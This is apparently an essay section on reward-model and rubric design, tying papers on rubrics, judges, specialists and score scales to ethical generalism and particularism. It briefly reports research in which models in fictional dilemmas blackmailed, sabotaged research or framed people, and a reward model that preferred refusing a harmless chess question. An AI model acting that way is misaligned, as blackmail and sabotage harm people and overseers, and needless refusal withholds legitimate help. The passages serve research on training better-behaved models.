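Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained language models with rubrics in medicine and science. For each prompt, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the label sets the weight. During training, another language model decides which criteria each new response meets. The reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight:

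r(x,y) = Σ w_j c_j(x,y) / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if response y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Checking the final answer to a maths problem is the special case with only one criterion.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. A formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric to two invented replies. One calculates the 780 mEq from the patient's figures and recommends giving all of it. The other reads, in full, "About 150 mEq over the first four hours."

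| Criterion | Weight | "Give all 780" | "About 150" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the working, then the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the base deficit calls for caution | 0.3 | No | No |
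| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | No |
| Score | 5.3 | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 | 1.0/5.3 = 0.19 |

The riskier reply scores higher because its points for arithmetic make up for the wrong dose. A stricter rule wouldn't help much. The language model that wrote the rubric was told to call a criterion essential if missing it would make a response invalid, and by that test both replies are invalid. A doctor would probably say that the formula matters only as a step towards a safe dose, so using it earns little credit when the dose is wrong.

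Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed sum, though it's harder to see why a response got its score. The judge has to weigh the criteria without a formula, much as Ross thought people weigh duties. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher than models trained with a judge that had no rubric on HealthBench, a test that marks replies in medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. They also scored up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test, so they hadn't just learned to satisfy checklists.

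### General criteria and criteria for one prompt

Gunjal and colleagues compared these rubrics with a general one used for every prompt. The general rubric gave equal weight to whether a response was correct, complete, concise and useful to the person asking. Models trained with it did worse, which the researchers attribute to requirements and common mistakes that it didn't cover.

The comparison isn't quite fair to general criteria. A rubric that requires "about 150 mEq" already contains much of the answer, while one that requires correct information leaves the judge to determine what is correct. Another of their experiments, scored on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, helps separate the effect of specific criteria from that of knowing the answer.

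| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Prompt-specific criteria helped a great deal even when their author hadn't seen a reference answer, and seeing one added about four points. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a language model wrote from a reference answer. But clinicians had approved HealthBench's reference answers, so both sets of rubrics drew on professional knowledge.

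The general criteria could still be a sound standard. A good reply about acidosis is correct, complete, concise and useful, and those four merits may explain why each item belongs on the longer list. But they could be a poor guide for a judge who doesn't know the right dose.

### When rubrics make judges worse

A rubric can also lower a judge's accuracy. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, which has pairs of responses to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time with no rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When it saw eight sample responses before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

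Their own method starts from such a rubric and reached 73.3%. It splits any criterion that more than two of the eight samples meet, since a criterion that most responses satisfy can't separate them. It also discards criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's, and removes or downweights overlapping criteria.

Overlap matters because a sum can count one merit several times. Suppose m equally weighted criteria each favour the better response by μ on average, with noise of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between the noise in any two. Shen and colleagues' upper bound on the chance of a wrong verdict then becomes

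exp(−R/2), where R = mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

If ρ is 0, R is twenty times as large with twenty criteria as with one. If ρ is 0.25, it is only about 3.5 times as large, and no number of criteria can make it more than four times as large. The bound also assumes that every criterion tends to favour the better response, which, for responses to a single prompt, is a statistical version of atomism.

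Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) report similar failures in *Beyond Rubrics*. The language model Qwen3-8B judged 57.0% of RewardBench 2 correctly without a rubric and 50.6% with rubrics it had generated. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%, and both models lost accuracy on the original RewardBench. In a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures, the most common problems were missing criteria (34%) and misaligned or rigid ones (24%). Yue and colleagues mainly blame writing rubrics without seeing the responses. They also blame the format, because judges usually apply the criteria "individually and unconditionally".

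That phrase nearly defines atomism with fixed weights. Judges who apply criteria individually ignore how one merit affects another, and judges who apply them unconditionally ignore the circumstances in which a merit doesn't count. Writing a separate rubric for each prompt solves only part of the problem. Such rubrics can include humour for banter and omit it for a condolence, but they don't allow what counts as a merit to vary between two replies to the same prompt, as a holist would, which is where the acidosis rubric went wrong. An atomist could repair that rubric with a more complex criterion, and "shows the working, then the lower dose" is already one.

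Another fix is to keep the checklist and add a judgement of the whole response. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this because separately scored criteria may miss interactions between a response's qualities. They average the rubric score with an overall rating. If the prompt sets limits such as a word count, the average also includes the results of a program that checks them. This raised one judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 80.0% to 85.1%. Their rubrics came from the prompt alone, so writing criteria without seeing any responses isn't always harmful, at least when other scores can compensate.

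### Instructions for a whole domain

Yue and colleagues instead propose an "evaluation skill", a set of instructions that a judge uses for every prompt in a domain. It includes a procedure as well as principles. For example, it might specify when factual accuracy takes priority over following the prompt's instructions, or how to break a tie.

They develop each skill from about 100 cases with known verdicts. The judge attempts the cases, and a strong language model compares its attempts with the correct verdicts and drafts several contrasting procedures. The researchers keep the procedures that work best on these cases, have the language model add principles, and again select the most accurate version. With these skills, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 57.0% to 70.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%.

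The new format may not account for most of the improvement. The language model that wrote the skills learned from the benchmark's verdicts, while the models that generated rubrics were not given them. The procedure also seems to matter little. Qwen3-8B scored 69.8% with a skill that contained only principles, within a point of its score with the full version. Yue and colleagues explain that principles can express conditions with "if" clauses. Holistic generalists recommend a list of conditional principles, so this result gives their position some support, at least within a domain.

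The skills transferred well between some domains and very badly between others. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with using no skill.

| Skill developed on | Tested on | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | The same domain | +23.2 |
| Chat (RM-Bench) | Factuality (RewardBench 2) | +13.8 |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | Factuality (RewardBench 2) | −21.3 |
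| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | Focus (RewardBench 2) | −7.7 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | The same domain | +17.0 |
| Reasoning (RewardBench) | Mathematics (RM-Bench) | +32.3 |

When the researchers took a skill developed on one set of mathematics or reasoning questions and used it on another, it always helped, sometimes more than the skill developed for that other set. But instructions for judging whether a response stays focused on the question made the judge far worse at judging facts. Domain names are also a poor guide to where a skill will work. The skill developed on RM-Bench's chat questions lowered accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions by 4.5 points, and even the skill developed for RewardBench's chat questions lowered it slightly.

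Yue and colleagues then tried to write one skill for JudgeBench's four subjects together. The resulting instructions typically had separate branches for different subjects. They helped stronger judges, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did no better with them and sometimes slightly worse, perhaps because the smaller models couldn't follow so many conditions. If so, whether a standard can be written down depends partly on the judge using it. Someone who believes each subject has its own standard would also write instructions with a branch for each subject, so the instructions' success with stronger judges doesn't show that the subjects share one standard.

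### How much of people's preferences criteria can capture

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much a large search for criteria leaves out. They collected 317 million judgements that people had already made of 2.8 million texts, rather than asking annotators for new ones. These provide 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Some of the judgements are gatekeepers' decisions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Others are experts' selections, such as prizes, or crowd reactions, such as upvotes and citations.

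For each task, the researchers trained three models to predict the verdicts:

- **V** uses only the results of computer programs, such as whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass.
- **VA** also uses a language model's scores on written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud.
- **VAT** reads the text itself as well as those scores.

The verifiability gap, VA − V, measures what criteria capture that programs miss. The articulability gap, VAT − VA, measures what a network can learn from the text and the verdicts that the criteria miss. For example, on upvotes for Reddit stories, VA scored 0.665 and VAT scored 0.792, where guessing scores 0.5. The criteria therefore achieved 57% (0.165/0.292) of VAT's improvement over guessing.

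| Domain | Share of the full model's improvement that criteria missed |
| --- | --- |
| Academic research | 36% for prizes, 39% for acceptance, 42% for citations |
| Fiction | 43% for Reddit upvotes, none for experts' best-of lists |
| Coding | 8% to 28%, depending on the task |
| Mathematics | 8% to 26%, depending on the task |
| Humour | About 15% for upvotes on Reddit jokes |
| Journalism, and law and policy | No more than 15% overall |

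These shares vary less between tasks than the ones Movva and colleagues found for named features varied between datasets.

Programs alone captured between 13% and 80% of the full model's improvement, so even in mathematics they missed at least 20%. On a mathematics forum, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker accepted, scoring 0.55 at best, while criteria such as a brief argument with no skipped steps scored about 0.65. Criteria such as misdirection captured most of what the full model learned about jokes, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be hard to explain. Programs captured only about a third of what those criteria did.

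A longer search would probably not have closed the gaps. On the Reddit stories, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate a limit of 0.668. They used capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If the latest round of searching improved the score by G, and a share μ of its proposals were new, later rounds should add no more than about G × μ/(1 − μ). With G = 0.004 and μ = 0.3, the most they should add is about 0.0017. The estimate assumes that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria early.

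Clues unrelated to quality, such as traces of when someone posted a story, might also inflate the full model's score. As the researchers corrected for up to 70 such clues, its score on the Reddit stories fell from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73. If that limit is compared with the criteria's limit of 0.668, the criteria would account for about 73% of the improvement instead of 57%. The gap remains on the least favourable estimates, but it is about half as large.

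Criteria captured experts' selections best and crowds' reactions worst, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people judging (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues link this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a group whose norms change too often for anyone to write down.

The gaps also affect which responses a reward model would choose. When the full model and the criteria picked different papers as the most likely to be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. For accepted mathematics answers, it was right 1.4 times as often. Among stories written by language models, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Training on the criteria might therefore make stories worse in ways the criteria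 don't measure, although the researchers haven't tested this yet.

### Unstated and unstatable

Spangher and colleagues rightly do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge. Their criteria came from language models' proposals and a collection of existing rubrics and guidance. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good fiction editor might have captured more.

People could also put some of the remainder into words. Two annotators looked at texts that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria, and often named what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They found it harder to say what made a twist good. Novelty may be a different problem, where the judge lacks information even though the standard, "the idea should be new", is easy to write down. A judge that reads one story at a time can't tell whether fifty others have used the same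 idea, whereas the full model was trained on those other stories.

The remainder is therefore compatible with McDowell's view but doesn't establish it. It also gives generalists some support. The full model predicted verdicts on texts it had never seen, so there must be a pattern to learn, though perhaps not one that anyone can state.

A small gap doesn't show that a standard is codifiable either. The criteria for mathematics include "airtight steps", and one for stories is whether "micro-tension keeps pages turning". Applying the first requires recognizing an airtight step, which the language model learned to do from human writing, not from the rubric. Programs come closer to stating a standard in purely descriptive terms, but they captured much less. People who think evaluative concepts are shapeless would expect this, but so would Väyrynen, who allows principles to contain evaluative words.

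### Principles as guides in training

Principles that are too vague to score a response may still help a model learn. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on judgments from a model that followed written principles. A single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", was enough to make their largest models broadly harmless, though longer lists of principles gave finer control over particular harms.

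In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, compared several kinds of training. They tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the responses in the training data also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

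A different kind of conversation was even more effective per token. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test, and the resulting model behaved better on a separate, broader assessment. The constitution mattered, because the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the relevant part of it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

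Generalists can take this as evidence that principles carry over to new situations better than examples do. But most of the advice consisted of reasons for acting in particular cases, and Dancy also thinks that people learn from cases by seeing what made the difference. The documents about the constitution are better evidence for generalism, although the accompanying stories were also about particular cases.

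These experiments trained a model to act, and a reward model might learn differently. However, the researchers also tried using the reward model from Claude's ordinary training to select the best transcripts. This worked even less well than removing the transcripts in which the assistant gave in. They think its standard of appropriate behaviour in such situations was poor.

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' best methods may be exceptions, but success on one family of dilemmas and one broader assessment falls far short of showing good judgement in every domain.

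### A different rubric for every prompt

Even if the best rubrics differ from one prompt to the next, which might seem to favour particularists, generalists can point out that a general procedure produces them. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write criteria for each prompt in five fixed roles: a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. One prompt asks for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A single generic evaluator favoured a response that listed them all, while the five roles produced criteria that favoured admitting this was impractical and setting a narrower scope. One judge scored 74.8% on JudgeBench with the five roles, compared with 67.8% with a single evaluator.

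The instruction "write criteria as an expert would" doesn't explain why any criterion belongs on the list. Holistic generalists could compare it to Holton's compost heap, but in that example the worms' needs explain why the advice varies. The instruction is closer to Harman's "divide at the widest gap", a rule for reaching verdicts that doesn't explain what makes them right. Most of the standard is in what the language model has already learned about experts.

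The variation doesn't support particularism much either. The acidosis rubric requires 150 mEq and a rubric for another patient would require something else, but "recommend a safe dose" could be the standard in both. Only the medical facts differ, and even an atomist expects those to change the criteria. Particularists need cases in which a general criterion gives the wrong verdict even though the judge knows all the facts needed to apply it.

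*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training language models to search for information, looks for what such criteria have in common. A language model compares successful and failed attempts at a question and drafts criteria for a good search. Once enough drafts accumulate, it merges recurring ideas into criteria that apply to every question. Training with these criteria raised average accuracy by up to 4.2 points over standard methods. This shows that criteria drawn from particular questions can reflect general principles, though all the questions were factual and required several searches.

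ARBOR also drops a criterion once it no longer separates the attempts, which can happen because the model has learned to meet it every time. The criterion may still be part of what makes a search good, though it is no longer a useful guide. For the same reason, a developer with the complete standard for good responses would still give the judge a different rubric for each prompt, listing only the criteria likely to separate the responses.

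## One reward model, many, or one built from specialists

Each philosophical position makes some reward model designs look more promising than others. None of them settles which design to build, because a single network can learn many standards and developers can also train several networks on the same standard.

The simplest design is one model trained on a mixture of data from every domain. The model has to learn to tell from the prompt which considerations apply. The alternatives are to give the model separate scores to weigh, train separate models, or have the model write new criteria for each prompt.

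### Weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced an influential early design called ArmoRM. It first predicts 19 ratings of a response, including helpfulness, correctness and wordiness. A small "gating" network then reads only the prompt and produces a weight for each rating. The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to one:

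r(x,y) = Σ g_i(x) r_i(x,y)

The researchers thought fixed weights were too rigid, because safety should count most when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous response but hardly matters for help with a maths problem. Suppose one reply is rated 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another is rated 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, the first reply scores higher overall, 0.83 to 0.54. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the second scores higher, 0.78 to 0.41.

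Although the weights vary, the gate can't make a merit count against a response. If humour were one of the ratings, its weight could fall to zero for a grieving writer but no lower. ArmoRM is therefore closer to Ross's view than to Dancy's. Most of the ratings rose with length and the gate couldn't penalise it, so the researchers had to subtract part of the wordiness rating from the others before the gate weighed them. A holist could still use the design, since each rating comes from a network that has read the prompt, and the helpfulness rating for a joke might already be low when the writer is grieving.

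ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size. It did much better on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and hard chat questions (76.8 against 65.1), but slightly worse on easy chat. Its training data also included detailed ratings that the ordinary model's did not, so the improvement may not come entirely from the gate.

### Separate models and routers

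Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, trained a separate reward model for each of four domains: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. They had ChatGPT answer each of about 13,000 questions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. For each domain's training data, they counted the answer from the matching role as the best, such as the researcher's answer for academia.

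The same two answers to the same question therefore have opposite labels in different domains. A single model that sees only the question and the answers can't match both labels, but a separate model for each domain can, because choosing the model specifies the domain. Adding "this is for a talk show" to the question would give a single model the same information. The dataset was built on the assumption that standards differ between domains, so it can't test whether they do.

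Models trained directly on one domain's pairs were right 77.9% of the time, averaged over the four domains. When Cheng and colleagues first trained the model on Anthropic's general helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average rose to 83.1%. General training helped the specialists even in domains whose labels conflicted with one another. Specialising made the models worse at general judgements, but the researchers largely prevented this by also training them to predict the text of the preferred answers.

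A router can automatically choose which of these models to use for each prompt. *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (2024) describes a router within a single network that sends each input to a few "expert" layers and combines their outputs. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes a router that chooses among complete reward models. It first learns from preference data which models tend to be right on which prompts. During reinforcement learning, it keeps a probability distribution over each model's usefulness, draws a random value from each distribution and uses the model with the highest draw. Models with short records still get tried occasionally because their usefulness is more uncertain.

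This router outperformed both the best single reward model and methods that combined several models' scores. The models evidently had different strengths, but these strengths could come from differences in training data as easily as from differences in what makes responses good.

### Criteria written for each query

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model called DeepSeek-GRM. Given a query and some responses, it writes principles for judging them, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. It can repeat this up to 32 times with different principles and add up the scores. If one response gets 7, 6 and 8 and another gets 8, 5 and 6, the first response wins by 21 to 19 despite losing the first round. A second model can discard rounds whose principles or critiques look unsound.

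DeepSeek-GRM chooses which principles to write. Reinforcement learning rewards it when it gives the highest score to the response labelled best. Its average accuracy over several benchmarks was 69.9% with one round of writing principles and scoring, 71.0% with 32 rounds, and 72.8% when a second model removed weak rounds. Without principles, the one-round figure fell to 67.5%, so the principles probably influence the model's verdicts.

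The researchers also trained an ordinary reward model from the same starting point. Its average was close, at 68.6%, but it did better on questions with checkable answers (66.7% against 59.8%) and much worse on RMB's tests of helpfulness and harmlessness (57.9% against 69.0%).

An earlier experiment shows how much the quality of the principles matters. When GPT-4o used principles it had written itself, its accuracy on hard chat questions barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. They needed the right answers to make that selection, so the result shows that GPT-4o could write useful principles but not that it could identify them.

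### What each position favours

The table matches each position with the design it favours and the failure it predicts for other designs.

| Position | Favoured design | Predicted failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomistic generalism | One model with a shared list of merits, perhaps reweighted for each prompt | Separate models waste data relearning the same merits |
| Holistic generalism | One model that learns or writes conditional principles | A model whose merits can't change direction rewards jokes to the bereaved |
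| Particularism | One model trained on varied cases, with no fixed list | Fixed lists and domain specialists fail on unusual cases within a domain |
| Domain-relative standards | A specialist for each kind of task, perhaps later combined in one network | Mixed training blurs standards that should stay separate |

An atomist would expect Cheng and colleagues' finding that general training helps specialists, but the finding doesn't rule out domain-relative standards, since the standards for different domains may overlap. DeepSeek-GRM is harder to assign to one position. Particularists can approve of the way it writes new criteria for each case, while holistic generalists can say it has learned unstated rules about which criteria to write.

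### Practical reasons for choosing a design

Much of the choice depends on compute and speed rather than on what makes responses good. A generative reward model may write thousands of words before each score, and DeepSeek-GRM may do so 32 times. The survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that developers who need many scores quickly may do better with small models, or with a model that uses little compute and passes only some cases to one that uses more.

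When data is scarce, it is better to start from a general model. A hospital with 500 judged replies could fine-tune a general reward model on them without sending its records anywhere, but it couldn't train a good one from scratch. Fine-tuning would be sensible whether or not medicine has its own standard of good response.

Designs with visible parts are easier to audit. If 40% of ArmoRM's score for a reply came from helpfulness and 60% from length, a developer could see the problem and correct it. Separate models have a similar advantage, because a company can retrain its legal model without having to recheck the one that scores poetry.

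Routers sometimes pick the wrong specialist. Suppose the right specialist is correct 80% of the time, the wrong one 60%, and a general model 77%. If the router picks the right specialist nine times out of ten, overall accuracy is 78%, slightly better than the general model. If it does so only eight times out of ten, accuracy falls to 76%, and the general model alone would be better.

### Training specialists and combining them

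*RM-OPD* examines whether one model can keep the abilities of several specialists. It trains generative reward models on about 74,000 pairs, split almost equally between mathematics, code and safety.

They first explain why mixed training can go wrong. Let L_e be the training loss in domain e (lower is better), g_e its gradient, λ_d the weight on domain d, and η the step size. One step of mixed training changes the loss in domain e by about

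ΔL_e ≈ −η (λ_e‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d g_e·g_d), where the sum covers every other domain d.

The first term is the improvement from the domain's own data. The sum is the effect of the other domains' data, which is harmful when the gradients point in opposing directions. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for mathematics and (−2, 1) for safety, each with a weight of ½. For mathematics, the bracket is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½, so its loss rises by ½η. For safety, it is ½ × 5 + ½ × (−2) = 1½, so its loss falls by 1½η. The combined loss still falls, and training continues while the model gets worse at mathematics.

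The researchers saw this trade-off on RewardBench as they added domains to the training mixture.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Each added domain lowered accuracy in mathematics. But training on mathematics alone raised accuracy in code by nearly five points, so training on one domain can also help in another.

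The proposed solution is to train a specialist in each of the three domains, then distil them into one new model, the "student". The student writes critiques of responses from all three domains. For each word or part of a word in a critique, the specialist in that domain computes how likely it would have been to write the same thing. If the student gave "correct" a probability of 0.4 and the specialist gives it 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes the student less likely to write "correct" there. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the final verdict, so a critique that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning gets full credit.

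Critiques of mathematics were so long that they made up 63% of the text, compared with 15% for safety, so the researchers weighted the three domains equally. Without equal weighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety. They also showed the specialists written criteria for their domains but hid them from the student, which raised the student's overall accuracy by 1.7 points and made its critiques about a quarter longer.

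The next table gives average accuracy over 16 tests in the three domains, for models built from two different language models.

| Reward model | Built on Qwen2.5 | Built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 66.31% | 63.08% |
| Mixed training | 71.45% | 72.72% |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 77.41% | 75.11% |
| Specialists distilled into one model | 75.41% | 76.06% |

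Distillation clearly beat mixed training. It also slightly beat the specialists in one case, but stayed two points behind them in the other.

Interference between domains explains only part of the shortfall of mixed training. On four mathematics tests, the DeepSeek-based specialist averaged 86.9% and the mixed model 81.8%. The mixed-training baseline reached 83.9% when given only mathematics, so adding the other domains accounts for about two of the five points. Distillation was barely better than the baseline when both were given only mathematics (84.1%), but about four points better when both were given all three domains. This suggests that its main advantage lies in combining domains.

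Two domains might share a standard but require different skills, so interference between them doesn't prove that their standards differ. In one example in *RM-OPD*, a user asks for the best way to destroy an opponent in chess. The mixed model preferred a reply that refused and recommended sportsmanship, while the distilled model preferred brief advice about controlling the centre of the board. Recognising a harmless figure of speech is a different skill from checking algebra, even if both are meant to help the user. The specialists' criteria also overlap, since all three sets warn against rewarding a response for its length. And the distilled model beat the safety specialist on safety, by 78.6% to 76.4%, which would be surprising if it had learned nothing useful from the other domains.

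Outside the training domains, the distilled model beat the mixed one on chat (60.98% against 58.14%) and at picking the best of several pieces of writing, but did worse at comparing pairs of creative writing pieces (64.96% against 67.72%).

These results can both be true because picking the best piece requires getting every comparison right. Suppose two prompts each have three comparisons. A judge that gets two right for each prompt is correct on 67% of pairs but never finds the best piece. A judge that gets all three right for one prompt and none for the other is correct on only 50% of pairs, yet finds the best piece half the time. A developer choosing a reward model for creative writing therefore needs to know how it will be used.

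During distillation, the dataset's label decides which specialist supervises each prompt. That works for a proof, but the man's request for a funny explanation of his gout would go to a specialist in either medicine or comedy, and the student might never learn to balance the two. The student also copies its specialists' confident mistakes.

### Whether one model changes its criteria

A single reward model is adequate only if it changes its ranking of responses when the prompt calls for it. *RMGAP* tests for this with 1,097 items. Language models wrote four responses to each original prompt that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then compared the four and wrote new prompts to suit each one. In an item on armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a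 prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

The table shows the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best ordinary reward model of the 24 configurations tested.

| Test | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between two responses | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 69.97% |
| Choosing the best of four | 56.1% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 53.4% | 49.16% |

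The highest average accuracy at choosing the best of four responses was 49.27%, from a much larger language model that ranked all four at once. A model that ignored the prompt would score 50% on pairs and 25% on the best of four. The best models change their rankings to suit the prompt, but they still choose the wrong response about half the time.

They also change their rankings when only the wording of the prompt changes. Skywork's model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt only 58% of the time, and the larger language model did so 16% of the time. Consistency alone doesn't make a scorer good, though, because one that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

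A high score on this test wouldn't settle whether reasons change direction. The researchers checked the mathematics and code answers for correctness and excluded refusals from the safety items, so the responses in an item differ mainly in style. The prompts also indicate which style is wanted, so a model could pass by following one fixed rule, "match the requested style", which is compatible with all four positions. By contrast, the bereaved man who writes about his father doesn't mention that he would rather not have a joke. The test's right answers also come from the language models that wrote the prompts, not from people's choices, though the researchers inspected a fifth of the data by hand.

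### Why scores on different prompts aren't comparable

Even a reward model that ranked every set of replies correctly might have no common scale across prompts. Take a trained reward model r(x,y) and add any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt, to give r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x). Then

r′(x,y1) − r′(x,y2) = r(x,y1) + c(x) − r(x,y2) − c(x) = r(x,y1) − r(x,y2).

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so r and r′ give the same probability for every pair and receive the same penalty in training. No number of ordinary preference judgements would favour r over r′, even if c were 0 for posts about cats, 50 for questions about ibuprofen and −7 for messages about a death.

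This is harmless when a developer only compares replies to the same prompt, as in best-of-N sampling. It matters when the same threshold applies to replies to different prompts. Suppose a company sends users any reply that scores above 1 and passes the rest to an employee. A good condolence that scores 3 under r would go to the user, but under r′ it would score −4 and go to the employee.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much these offsets matter in practice. It pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. People had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The average was 2.83 for responses chosen at random, and between 3.20 and 3.33 for those chosen by six reward models. The paper then subtracted each prompt's typical score, estimated from other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt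 unchanged, but lowered the average helpfulness of the chosen responses by 0.07 to 0.33.

So the offsets contained useful information, even in the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, a method that doesn't directly reward learning it. This may be because a network uses the same internal signals of quality for many prompts, so its scores tend to be higher for prompts whose available responses are better. But the information wasn't reliable enough for a fixed threshold. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of the data kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in a related dataset.

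Combining several models' scores is also difficult because the models use different scales. According to *reward-lens* (2026), the typical gap between a better and a worse response is 4 to 10 points for one Skywork reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If the Skywork model scores one reply 4 points higher and ArmoRM scores the other 0.1 higher, adding the scores puts the first reply ahead by 3.9, even though 0.1 is a large gap for ArmoRM. The difference is partly one of units, because ArmoRM's training multiplied its scores by a number that started at 100 before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. With a multiplier near 100, a gap of 0.05 for ArmoRM would mean about the same as a gap of 5 for the Skywork model.

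A router avoids both problems if the same specialist scores every reply to a given prompt. It fails if it sends a funny eulogy to the comedy specialist and a solemn one to the condolence specialist, then compares their scores.

Normalising scores within each prompt removes the offset. If a developer adds 50 to each of the four scores for the replies about the cat, their average also rises by 50, so subtracting the average gives the same results as before. Dividing by the spread removes differences of scale. But normalising also discards information about how good the replies are as a group and how large the gaps between their scores are. The best of four terrible condolences gets a positive value, and two replies that score 2.00 and 2.01 get −1 and +1, the same values as two that score 0 and 5.

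Developers can instead collect data that fixes the offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some models to match both the average human rating for each prompt and the rating differences between responses to that prompt. For the larger of two model sizes, this raised the average rating of the chosen responses by 0.12 points compared with training only on the differences, but accuracy within prompts fell from 76.1% to 75.3%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses another option, comparing responses to different prompts. The difference r′(x1,y1) − r′(x2,y2) includes c(x1) − c(x2), so enough of these comparisons would fix every offset up to a single constant.

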